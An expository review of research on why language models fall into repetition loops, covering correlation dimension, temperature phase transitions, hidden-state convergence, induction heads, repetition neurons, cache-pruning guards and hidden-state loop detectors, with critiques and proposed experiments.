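Two language models, DeepSeek-R1-14B and GPT-5-mini, scored the texts from 0 to 10 for coherence, syntax and how much the text moved forward. Damped and undamped texts scored similarly, with average coherence scores from DeepSeek of 8.27 and 8.26, for example. But the test was meant to look for side effects, so it included only uncollapsed texts at temperatures of 1.0 or 1.2. It doesn't show whether the texts rescued at 0.7 are any good.

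One set of scores casts doubt on the cut-off. GPT-5-mini gave the 1,000-token texts that had not collapsed only 2.51 for forward movement without damping and 2.22 with it. The instructions to the judges reserved scores below 3 for major failures, including repetition loops. But DeepSeek gave the same texts about 7. If GPT-5-mini's scores are more accurate, a text can stay above the cut-off of 8 and still fail to move forward.

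### Why the cut-off is 8 when normal text scores 6.5

On the scale of the 2025 study, where normal text has a dimension of about 6.5, a cut-off of 8 would class most good writing as collapsed. With Qwen2.5-32B, only two of the 60 encyclopedia articles scored above 8.

The two studies fit the slope over different distances. Du and Tanaka-Ishii give the earlier range as roughly 100 to 500. In 2026 they used 500 to 1,200, because at shorter distances the measurement jumped every few tokens. The graph of $\log C$ against $\log \varepsilon$ isn't perfectly straight, so the slope depends on the range, and the two numbers are on different scales. The score also depends on the text. On the 2025 scale, the Heidegger article scored between 7.59 and 8.69 depending on the model, well above the average.

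So the two figures don't contradict each other, but the cut-off applies only in its own setting. Scoring the real article's next 1,000 tokens over the longer range would help. If they stayed well above 8, a fall below 8 would be a clear departure from normal text for this prompt. The cut-off would need checking again for other prompts. Du and Tanaka-Ishii extended the experiment to 60 articles, with 96 continuations of 4,000 tokens each, and compared the dimension directly. It stayed higher with damping in most cases.

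### Log-probabilities and hidden states

The claim is about the model's internal trajectory, but the dimension comes from its output probabilities. The model computes its token scores from the last hidden state by a fixed linear map, and the log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant at each position. So unless the map discards information, the log-probability vectors have the same dimension as the last layer's states in the limit of small distances. Over a limited range of larger distances, the slopes can still differ.

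Du and Tanaka-Ishii defined the full state as the probabilities of all possible continuations, and showed in 2024 that next-token probabilities give only a lower bound on its dimension. The measured dimension can therefore fall while that of the full state stays the same. In 2025 they tried to recover more of the state by joining the vectors of three or five successive tokens. The slopes hardly changed at small distances, which suggests that single vectors already contain much of the relevant information. At larger distances the slopes rose, which they attributed to accumulated noise.

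In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) examined the hidden states of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters under greedy decoding. They found fractal structure, especially in the last layers, and many close returns to earlier states. They also added a tiny disturbance to the vectors representing the prompt and compared the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The hidden states of the two runs typically moved closer together as long as both chose the same tokens, then jumped apart once a token differed. In about 10% of cases the distances changed in some other way.

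Jaca and colleagues interpret this as chaos and compare it to the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose trajectories stay on a low-dimensional attractor while nearby ones separate. The dimension can therefore be low whether nearby trajectories converge or diverge, so measuring it can't replace a disturbance test. Their experiment didn't study loops. In a loop, the next token is nearly certain and small disturbances rarely change it, so the phase in which the states approach each other could last much longer.

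### Is there a critical temperature?

The toy model has a critical temperature below which the point gets trapped, and language models may have one too. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) studies thousands of texts that Pythia-160M generated at different temperatures, without top-p or other truncation. It replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measures how strongly the tag at one position predicts the tag at a later one.

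At temperature 1.6, this correlation faded quickly with distance. At 1.0, it declined slowly, roughly in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.2, as it does in natural text. At 0.4, it levelled off above zero, which loops can explain. Suppose half of the texts loop on a list of names and the other half on a phrase without any. You can then tell from any position in a text whether names will appear arbitrarily far ahead. Nakaishi and colleagues also added up the correlations over the whole text. The total grew in proportion to the text's length below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. They conclude that the model undergoes a phase transition, a sharp change in behaviour like a magnet losing its magnetization when heated. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and models in five other languages gave similar results.

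They contrast the repetitive phase with simple limit cycles. A limit cycle has one period, but the collection of low-temperature texts contained many, and the number grew with the length of the text. Individual texts were much simpler. One repeated "The number of schools in the United States" with a period of nine tags, and others had periods of 12 and 18. This variety shows that the model can fall into many different loops, but not whether each loop is a limit cycle.

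In the same experiment, the loops became longer and more natural as the model learned the language. After 128 training steps, most texts generated at low temperature repeated a single token, as in "the the the". The number of periods began to grow with text length only from about step 1,000.

Physicists often associate a slow decline like the one at temperature 1.0 with a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) tested this part of the argument in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*. They built an artificial language in which each symbol branches into two, for ten levels, giving texts of 1,024 tokens. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, so they didn't use a trained model. The correlations declined in the same slow way at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition, so a slow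 decline alone does not prove that there is a critical temperature.

However, the correlations in the artificial language never levelled off at low temperature, whereas those in Pythia did. Hierarchical structure and a low temperature apparently aren't enough to make text repetitive in this sense. Self-reinforcement is a plausible missing factor, since the artificial language has fixed rules and a phrase doesn't become more likely just because it has appeared before.

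In practice, the temperature at which loops begin depends on the length of the text. In Du and Tanaka-Ishii's experiments, standard decoding started to fail at temperatures of about 0.7 to 0.8 within 1,000 tokens. With 4,000 tokens, only 6% of the texts remained above the cut-off at temperature 1.0, and 55% at 1.2. These temperatures aren't directly comparable with Pythia's, because top-p and top-k make the choice of tokens less random. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that this dependence on length could explain why some modern models seldom repeat themselves even at low temperatures. The texts people ask for may be too short for repetition to set in.

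## A reasoning model that keeps starting again: near-identical states and attention to its own repetitions

The correlation dimension summarizes a whole trajectory. A more direct check for a loop is to compare the hidden state at one point in it with the state at the same point one repetition later. Duan and colleagues did this mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training an existing 14-billion-parameter model on the written reasoning of its much larger model, R1.

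### Tasks that provoke loops

To collect loops, Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 problems of each of seven kinds, and called the collection LoopBench. Three kinds require exact calculation to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division, and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps or conditions: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, shortest paths through grids with obstacles, and puzzles in which logicians deduce hidden numbers from what the others don't know.

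In a *numerical loop*, a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens. In a *statement loop*, one or more sentences repeat. Qwen3-32B produced a statement loop on a puzzle about twelve people. It found two consistent answers, wrote "I must have made a mistake", proposed another approach, and arrived at the same two answers. It repeated this cycle many times in the same words.

The table gives the share of LoopBench problems on which a model looped. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 and Claude at its default settings.

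| Model | Type | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | base | 20.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | commercial reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

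These models date from 2024 and 2025. All the open models were prone to numerical loops, but statement loops were common only in reasoning models. The DeepSeek model looped only three times on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest.

More random sampling reduced statement loops more than numerical loops. Between the least random settings (temperature 0.1) and the most random (temperature 1.0), the DeepSeek model's statement loops fell from 45% to 2%, while its numerical loops fell from 30% to 13%. All these runs used a mild repetition penalty, which, like the presence penalty that Chen and Wang tested, doesn't increase with further repetitions.

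Some of the problems are faulty. Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold because no answer should need more than 500 digits, yet one sample task asks for 700 decimal digits of √99980001. That root is exactly 9999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would be counted as a loop if the model writes one digit per token. Other numerical loops are errors. When dividing 1 by 193, one model repeated a block of about 50 digits, but the correct decimal repeats every 192 digits.

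Working through the statements confirms that the puzzle about twelve people has two solutions, one with four truth-tellers and one with five. Qwen3-32B had found both but kept rejecting the answer on the grounds that such puzzles normally have only one solution. Another sample task is to solve the Tower of Hanoi with disk 1 and disk 2 moving once each, which is impossible because the smaller disk has to move off the larger one and later back onto it. Duan and colleagues attribute statement loops to reasoning impasses, in which the model can neither solve the problem nor stop, and at least some of those impasses come from the problems themselves.

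### Nearly identical states

In both kinds of loop, entropy fell sharply toward zero when the text began to repeat, as it did in GPT-2's loops. It kept fluctuating in texts that didn't loop.

The nearly identical hidden states described earlier, at a "But" that opens a paragraph, come from statement loops. At every layer, Duan and colleagues compared the vectors for each occurrence of such a token with those from one repetition earlier. They compared the output of attention, the output of the feed-forward network (which processes each position separately), and the hidden state that results from both. The vectors differed clearly in ordinary reasoning, but in a loop they rapidly became more similar over the first repetitions. Two loops in Qwen3-8B showed the same trend.

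Duan and colleagues call this a state collapse and regard the loop as a distinct internal state, which simple classifiers can also distinguish from normal reasoning. But most of the similarity follows from the text alone. The two "But" tokens have the same embedding, so their hidden states can differ only through what attention adds from earlier tokens. Most current models encode position with a method called RoPE, in which position affects the match between two tokens only through the distance between them. Each "But" follows the same tokens at the same distances as far back as the loop extends, and only the text before that differs.

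Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that the effect of this difference vanishes. They consider a question followed by $N$ copies of a fixed block of tokens and then a fixed ending. As $N$ grows, the hidden state at each position in the ending approaches a finite limit in every layer, and states at the same position in different late copies become arbitrarily close. The theorem assumes unlimited context, bounded hidden states, and no positional information except RoPE.

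The block can be any text, and the model need not have written it. Hu and colleagues put up to 1,000 copies of a suggested answer into the prompts of six models and tracked how much each layer pushed the model toward that answer. With a tolerance of 10%, this contribution had settled in at least 87% of layers in every test. With a tolerance of 1%, the share ranged from 34% to 95%.

Repeated text should therefore produce near-identical states whether or not the loop is an attractor. Under the rule $x \to 0.5x + u$, a state that receives the repeating inputs 1, 3, 1, 3 also settles into a cycle, but this does not show where the inputs come from or whether they would resume after an interruption. A looping model's inputs are its own tokens, so the loop is an attractor only if the model also returns to choosing the same tokens after an interruption. A useful control would be to paste an unrelated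 sentence into a prompt many times and measure the model's states in the same way. If they converged just as fast, the state collapse would not be specific to loops that models generate themselves.

Under plain sampling, a loop that meets the theorem's conditions ends almost surely, though perhaps only after many thousands of copies. If the hidden states approach a limit, so do the scores of all tokens, and a token with a finite score always keeps some probability. The chance of leaving the loop during one copy therefore can't shrink to zero. For these loops, this rules out a case that Chen and Wang's analysis allowed, in which exits become rare so quickly that half of the loops never end.

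Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had earlier proved a narrower result in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. The final hidden states of a text and the same text with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, provided that all vectors are bounded and the influence of position fades to zero with distance. A loop like "the the the" adds one such copy at each step. The theorem doesn't apply to the twelve-token harbour sentence, because each full repetition adds twelve different tokens. RoPE also doesn't meet the condition on position, because its effect on the match between two tokens oscillates with distance instead of fading.

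The effect still appears in Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE. Barbero and colleagues found that after about 50 identical digits, one more digit changed the final representation by little more than the smallest difference the computer can store. At that point, a model can't reliably distinguish 50 copies from 51, so it can't stop based on how many times it has repeated a token. The representations converged more slowly when the digits varied. When the task was to copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct, presumably because an extra digit then changes the last digit's position within its group.

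### How attention feeds the loop

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to the model's pattern of attention. The attention weights form a V when plotted against position in the text. Much of the weight falls on the first few tokens, called attention sinks because they draw weight almost regardless of their content, and much of the rest falls on the most recent tokens, which the researchers define as the last 128.

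In ordinary writing, attention to recent tokens keeps a text coherent. But once a sentence has repeated several times, those recent tokens are all copies of it. A 20-token sentence fills the last 128 tokens during its seventh copy. At each position, the model then attends to earlier copies where the same words are followed by the same next word, which makes that word more probable. Writing that word makes the context even more uniform for the next step. Duan and colleagues also found that repeated text more than 128 tokens back received a growing share of the attention weight as the loop continued.

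Part of that increase would occur without any preference for repeated text. Suppose that attention is uniform, so that every token receives the same weight. After a prefix of $P$ tokens and $n$ copies of a loop of $L$ tokens, the loop's share of the weight is

$$\frac{nL}{P + nL}.$$

With a 1,000-token prefix and a 20-token loop, the loop makes up 17% of the text after 10 copies (200 of 1,200 tokens) and 67% after 100 (2,000 of 3,000). It gains attention weight simply because it takes up more of the text. To show that attention favours the repetitions, one would have to compare their weight per token with that of unrepeated text at a similar distance.

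The same example shows that comparing each repetition only with the one before can miss a slow drift. Under uniform attention, the output is a blend of the average value over the prefix and the average value over the loop. The blend moves by 1.4% of the distance between these averages from the 10th copy to the 11th, but by only 0.2% from the 100th to the 101st, so those last two states look almost the same. Yet after about 100 copies, a third of the weight is still on the prefix, so the blend has a third of the distance left to move. Comparing the 10th repetition with the 100th would reveal the drift, since the blend moves by half the distance between the two averages over that span.

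Real attention is far from uniform. A head that attended only to the sinks and the last 128 tokens would settle much sooner, and one that gave extra weight to the question would take longer. Under the theorem, the question's share of attention shrinks to zero as the copies accumulate. But Hu and colleagues found that a model sometimes kept its original answer despite 1,000 repetitions of a different one, so the question at the start of the text evidently still had some influence.

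### Interrupting the loop

Duan and colleagues could often end the loop by intervening, although they describe it as "nearly inescapable". They interrupted numerical loops after 20 repetitions and statement loops after three, inserted a short instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer", and let the model continue. The DeepSeek model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 68% of numerical loops and 68% of statement loops. Across the models tested, the figure ranged from 58% to 82%.

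This is one of the few experiments in which researchers disturbed a loop once and then left the model alone. But the disturbance was large and told the model what to do. A neutral sentence of the same length would better test whether the text tends to return to the loop. The experiment also measured only whether the reasoning ended, not whether the answer was right or whether the remaining third returned to the old loop or entered a new one. The paper describes the decoding as greedy in one place and as random sampling in another. Random sampling could have ended some loops by itself, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

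*LoopGuard* intervenes in the key-value cache instead of the text. Its loops come from a different benchmark, also called LoopBench. Of the 500 prompts, 300 require the model to extract names from long, noisy news transcripts into a structured list. The other 200 require it to interpret a story, correct itself, expand the interpretation and start again, without end. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, generated up to 2,500 tokens under greedy decoding.

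While the model writes, the guard watches the last 256 tokens for three signs:

- fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct
- a standard compression program shrinks the text to less than 12% of its size
- the top token has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six steps in a row

The guard acts if at least two of these hold and there is evidence that the repetition persists, such as a steady lack of new material. It then deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps only the first 32 tokens, a thin, evenly spaced sample of the distant text, and some recent tokens from outside the repetition, at most 1,024 in all. If the warning soon returns, the guard keeps fewer recent tokens.

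Without the guard, the two models looped on all of the extraction prompts and about 94% of the recursive ones. The guard reduced these rates to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Limiting the cache to 1,024 tokens didn't help on its own. The models still looped at least 97% of the time with a standard method that keeps the first and most recent tokens, and at least 99.8% of the time with another that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. The second result fits the attention account, because repeated tokens attract attention and the method therefore keeps them.

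Simpler versions of the guard also did worse.

| Version | Loop rate | Interventions per text |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100% | 0 |
| Pruning without a trigger | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| Trigger on high probability alone | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| Full guard | 1.3% | 4.8 |

These results are good evidence that the stored copies sustain the loop, but weaker evidence that concentrated attention does, because deleting the copies would weaken a loop under any explanation in which the model's output depends on its context. Deleting the same number of unrepeated tokens at the same moments would have helped separate the effect of removing the copies from the effect of deleting any tokens.

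The guard intervenes almost five times per text, but this count may overstate how often the loop returns. The guard can act again after 32 tokens, while its statistics cover the last 256, so some interventions may respond to old copies still in that window. The success rate is also somewhat generous, because the benchmark counts a repetitive text as a success if it stops before 2,480 tokens.

*LoopGuard* also gives a theoretical argument that the loop is an attractor. If the model's internal vectors nearly repeat from one cycle to the next, the attention scores nearly repeat too, and the paper derives a bound on the difference. This result is sound for models with RoPE. But the paper only sketches an argument that small disturbances die out, and the sketch assumes that the system shrinks disturbances near the loop. That is the property that makes a cycle an attractor, so the argument is circular.

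A more targeted intervention had a smaller effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, left the text and the cache in place and shifted reasoning models' attention weights toward the pattern seen in normal answers. This lowered the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Either misdirected attention explains only part of the looping, or the intervention only partly corrected the attention.

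Stopping the verbatim repetition also doesn't get the model unstuck. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that edits that suppressed exact loops in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters mostly turned them into endless self-correction in varied wording. The larger model generated thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, and once wrote "I am looping". *LoopGuard* acknowledges that this reworded repetition may not trigger its guard.

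## The attention heads and neurons that sustain a loop

Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. During training, some heads become induction heads, which copy from earlier text. Researchers have linked loops to these heads and to individual neurons elsewhere in the network, mostly by switching them off and counting how many texts still loop.

### How copying turns one repeat into a cycle

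An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it. Suppose a model has written the seven tokens "heavy snow fell on Oslo while snow". Position 3, "fell", carries the record "snow". At position 7 the current token is also "snow", so the induction head attends to position 3, where the record matches. It then copies "fell" from that position, which raises the score of "fell" as the next token.

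If the model writes "fell", the same steps produce "on", "Oslo" and "while". The earlier "while" came just before the second "snow", so the head promotes "snow" again and the text repeats, giving "snow fell on Oslo while snow fell on Oslo while". The cycle is five tokens long because the first two occurrences of "snow" are five tokens apart.

Words recur all the time in ordinary prose without starting a loop, since other parts of the network usually outweigh a single match. But each trip around the cycle adds another match. Suppose the head gives a matching position 50 times the attention weight of any other position, and 200 unrelated tokens come before the loop. After $n$ copies of the five-token cycle, the matches receive a share of

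$$\frac{50n}{50n + 4n + 200}$$

of the head's attention. That is 20% after one copy, 53% after five and 78% after twenty, and it levels off near 93%. Real heads are messier, but this is the shape of the curve that Xu and colleagues measured, and it requires no change in the head itself.

The two-head mechanism comes from studies of very small transformers. In larger models, researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences. *Some common confusion about induction heads* calls this behavioural description useful but incomplete. A head can behave this way without using the two-head mechanism.

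Repetitive training data seems to help these heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that the frequency and reliability of repeated word pairs in the data strongly affect their formation. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that models trained on repetitive text loop more. The heads form at a point in training that depends on batch size (the amount of text per training step) and context length, but not on model size. Differences in timing therefore probably don't explain why small models loop more than large ones.

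Loops can also form without an induction head. A model that predicts each word from only the previous one ends in a cycle under greedy decoding, and the "the the the" loops that Nakaishi and colleagues found early in Pythia's training may be this simpler kind.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

A neuron is one of the intermediate values in a layer's feed-forward network. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons involved in loops in four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons differed strongly, and the activation of the top ones kept rising as the repetition went on. These "repetition neurons" were most common in the last layer, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka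 and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer copy the repeated text.

To test whether the repetition neurons help cause loops or only become more active as a result of them, the researchers set these neurons to zero in 100 new looping texts per model, starting where each text began to repeat. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. In one text, Gemma-2B listed things to love about a home ("The garage? The driveway?") and then repeated "The driveway?" endlessly. With 600 neurons switched off, it wrote "The driveway?" once and went on to a normal paragraph about the home.

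Switching the repetition neurons on in 100 texts without loops caused many loops. In one text, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence, then began to copy sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying from the context in general. This test is weaker evidence than the first because switching on random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. Activating 500 repetition neurons also badly damaged Gemma-2B, raising its perplexity on ordinary text above 100.

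In the larger Gemma-7B, the neurons were mostly in the last layer. Switching them off prevented fewer loops than in Gemma-2B, but switching them on still caused many. Perhaps the larger model has more ways to sustain a loop, so losing one matters less.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) ran similar tests on features. These are combinations of activations that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model. Activating certain features made three models more repetitive, while activating the same number of ordinary features had no significant effect. Features for names were the most likely to cause repetition.

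### The cost of removing the copying parts

Copying is also useful. Given ten worked examples in its prompt, a model can often handle an eleventh. This ability, called in-context learning, depends partly on finding recurring patterns. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) measured how much of it Llama-3.1-8B loses without its repetition neurons or induction heads. The tasks were deliberately simple. In one, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to label strings such as "X H X H" as patterned and "Z E W F" as unpatterned.

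Removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers lowered the model's accuracy on patterned items by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing 250 from the last fifth of the layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points, and removing the top 3% of induction heads (31 of 1,024) lowered it by 53 to 77 points. The model also got better at labelling unpatterned items, so part of the loss reflects a shift toward the label "unpatterned" rather than a failure to detect the pattern.

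The same removals made looping texts less repetitive. Removing the late neurons cut the number of loops by up to 40%. Removing the top 3% of heads also cut it sharply, but removing more heads brought some of the repetition back. Doan and colleagues recommend removing only the middle neurons, which reduced repetition with little loss in translation quality. It lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, by less than 1 point, while removing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

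Doan and colleagues also removed the late neurons and the induction heads together, which reduced recognition by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. They interpret this as a cascade, in which the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But in a strict cascade, removing both would do no more damage than removing either one. The extra damage fits two partly independent routes at least as well. Establishing a cascade would require removing the heads and checking whether the neurons stop responding to repetition.

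### The same loop by two routes

Loops with identical text can differ inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 sentences written by people. Greedy decoding led to repetition in 82% of cases. They then pasted two copies of each repeated passage into a new prompt, without the original opening. The model produced the same cycle from the new prompt as from the original one, so they could compare the natural loop with the induced loop token by token.

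In natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle. In induced loops, it started low, increased greatly after the second copy, and eventually reached the same level as in natural loops. Some of the early difference follows from the design. Greedy decoding produced the first copy in a natural loop, so each of its tokens had the highest probability by definition. The induced loops used the same tokens without the text that had made them likely.

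The attention heads give better evidence of two routes. Mahaut and Franzon converted each head's output into token scores and checked whether it favoured the loop's next token or the strongest alternative. Two heads supported both natural and induced loops. In natural loops, they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the repeated passage, as one would expect of heads that copy from context. Another head, in layer 8, supported natural loops but opposed induced ones, and a head in layer 10 supported only induced ones. Many heads also gave weak support at once in natural loops, whereas in induced loops most were close to neutral and a few opposed the repetition more strongly with each cycle.

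A natural loop may therefore begin because of the preceding text, without much copying, and copying heads may sustain it after a cycle or two. Hiraoka and Inui's method would tend to miss the first phase, because it averages over the 30 tokens after the second copy begins. Experiments that paste copies into a prompt, such as Xu and colleagues', probably describe the later phase better than the start. The difference between the two kinds of loop may also depend on model size, since both relied on the same two heads in the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters.

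Natural and induced loops also responded differently to random sampling. Under greedy decoding, one natural prompt, "Justice League Doom Movie 720p HD Free Download", led the model to loop on an advertisement for a Mortal Kombat film. With top-p at 0.2, the model repeated the Justice League line instead, and at 0.6 it stopped looping. When the prompt already contained the Mortal Kombat line twice, the model repeated it at every setting, including sampling from all tokens. After several copies, induced loops generally kept their wording, whereas natural loops changed theirs more often.

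### Editing a single neuron

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* made permanent edits to four models in Google's Gemma 4 family. The researchers prompted each model with eight requests for lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. Each request ran with eight random seeds, with written reasoning on and off, giving 128 texts per model. A text counted as a loop if it ended in at least three copies of a span of 5 to 40 tokens, or if four list entries in a row were identical.

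The smallest model, E2B, looped in 13 of its 128 texts, and 12 of these were lists of constellations. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly right, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the loop's next token, then tried editing the neurons with the highest estimates. Setting the three strongest neurons in layer 10 to zero left four loops, each repeating a different constellation. Reversing the sign of just one of these three neurons eliminated all the loops.

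This result did not carry over well to new texts. The second test used new seeds and six prompts, four of which were rewordings of the originals.

| Model | Edit | Loops in the original 128 texts | Loops in 96 new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | 1 reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
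| 26B | 3 experts removed | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The 26B model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, so the researchers removed experts instead of neurons. On the new texts, the single-neuron edit fixed five loops but caused three others, and the number of texts that ended on their own fell from 90 to 81. The edit also lowered one score on an instruction-following test by 2.6 points. The two-neuron edit stopped more loops, but the lists covered 70% of the items instead of 80%.

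The best result was for E4B, where removing three neurons worked better than each of five random edits of the same size and left the lists about as complete as before. The edit to the 26B model did no better than random edits. In 48 longer runs of the 31B model, detected loops fell from 26 to 12, but cases of the endless self-correction described earlier rose from 6 to 26.

When the researchers ranked the neurons again using other loops, the rankings were only weakly correlated. Even for two loops on the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in the 31B model. The edits therefore don't identify a general loop circuit.

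In E2B, too, the layer that writes the repeated word can differ from the layer where an edit prevents the loop. In a loop on Scorpius, the first part of the name had a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the feed-forward network in layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, and single components in layers 14 and 15 had even larger effects. Yet removing neurons from layer 15 only made the model settle on another constellation. The neuron in layer 10 where an edit does prevent the loop changed the probability by less than 0.0001 at any one position. The researchers conclude that its influence builds up over hundreds of tokens and steers the text into the loop.

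### Is the circuit an alternative to the attractor?

These results support an explanation of loops without attractors. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make models waste computation, attributes loops to "coordinated repetition-promoting circuits" of heads, neurons and features. On this view, the model loops because it copies text from its context, and the hidden states are nearly identical because the text is.

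The circuit account can also explain why some repetition ends, whereas calling repetition an attractor suggests that it lasts. Language models asked to repeat one word many times often break off and produce unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, find that a long run of the same word disrupts the circuit that makes the first tokens act as attention sinks, and they trace the failure to this disruption.

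But a copying circuit could be the mechanism that produces the attractor. Switching the circuit off would then remove the attractor too, so the experiments above can't decide between the copying and attractor accounts. The attractor account also predicts that the text will return to the loop after a brief disturbance. The experiments don't test this because they leave their edits in place, as does the damping of the key-value cache. Whether copying would also return the text to the loop depends on which copies of the repeated text the heads read from.

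Suppose the snow sentence has repeated many times, and someone changes "Oslo" to "Bergen" in the latest copy. If the heads copy only from the latest occurrence, the next copy says "Bergen" and so do all later ones. The text still loops, but the disturbance never dies out, as with the cycle under $x \to 4 - x$. If the heads weigh all copies equally, "Oslo" wins by a large majority and the old loop returns. In between, let each copy have $\rho$ times the weight of the next newer one. The older copies then have a combined weight of

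$$\rho + \rho^2 + \rho^3 + \dots = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

relative to the latest, which exceeds 1 when $\rho$ is above one half. In this simplified case, the same copying circuit produces an attracting loop above that value and a loop that merely persists below it. There is a further complication right after "Bergen". The word has no earlier occurrence, so a strict induction head finds no match, and other parts of the network have to bring the text back to "while".

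An experiment could separate the two accounts. After a model falls into a loop under greedy decoding, the experimenter would change one word in the latest copy and let the model continue without further intervention. They would then check whether the original word returns and whether the hidden states move closer, copy by copy, to those of an undisturbed run. Repeating this with the induction heads weakened by 25%, 50% and 75% would show their role. If the heads cause the states to converge, the return should slow as the heads are weakened, and fail beyond some point. If the changed word persists in later copies, the circuit explains the repetition and there is no attraction to the original loop. Mahaut and Franzon's sampled texts could provide a first answer, because sampling sometimes picks a word outside the loop, but their averages combine those texts with others in which this never happened.

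Models that hardly copy would make a good comparison. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes two that were trained without the usual learning signal from tokens an induction head could have predicted. They were 66% and 89% less accurate than a normally trained model at continuing repeated random sequences. If they still fall into loops and return to them after a word is changed, something other than induction heads must be causing the return.

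## Whether the hidden state gives warning before the text repeats

If a repetition loop is an attractor, the model's hidden state should enter the loop's basin of attraction before the text starts to repeat. A monitor that reads the hidden states might then raise an alarm in time to stop the loop. Several groups have built such monitors, but much of their reported success is in recognizing loops that have already begun, which is easier.

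### Recognizing a loop under way

Duan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of looping text from those of normal reasoning. The input was the vector at one token for numerical loops and the average vector over a sentence for statement loops. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.8% in both models they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold, did as well as more complex ones.

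Detecting a verbatim loop from hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because late repetitions produce nearly identical states and a program that searches for repeated strings would also find the loop. Hidden states are more useful if the wording varies or if analysing the text itself would take too long.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, dealt with both problems. They split a model's reasoning into chunks at blank lines and compared the chunks using a text-embedding model, a separate network that turns a passage into a vector representing its meaning. A chunk counted as repetitive if its similarity to an earlier chunk was at least 0.99. By this measure, repetition made up more than 55% of the tokens that three small DeepSeek models generated when they answered graduate-level science questions under greedy decoding.

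Comparing chunks this way is too slow during generation. A text of 200 chunks contains 19,900 pairs, and every new chunk has to pass through the second network. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the reasoning model's own last-layer state at each blank line. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy on four test sets was 90% to 94% under greedy decoding and 78% to 94% at temperature 0.6.

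When the classifier flags two chunks in a row, the software cuts the text there, adds a prompt telling the model to finish, and allows it a fixed number of further tokens. On the science questions, this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output from an average of 12,974 tokens to 6,027, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%.

Xie and colleagues train their classifier on labels that come from the text, so it reproduces with less computation what a slower analysis of the text can already find. This is a more modest result than their description of models as "self-aware" when trapped in such loops suggests. It also doesn't test early warning, because the training labels turn positive only where a run of near-duplicate chunks begins.

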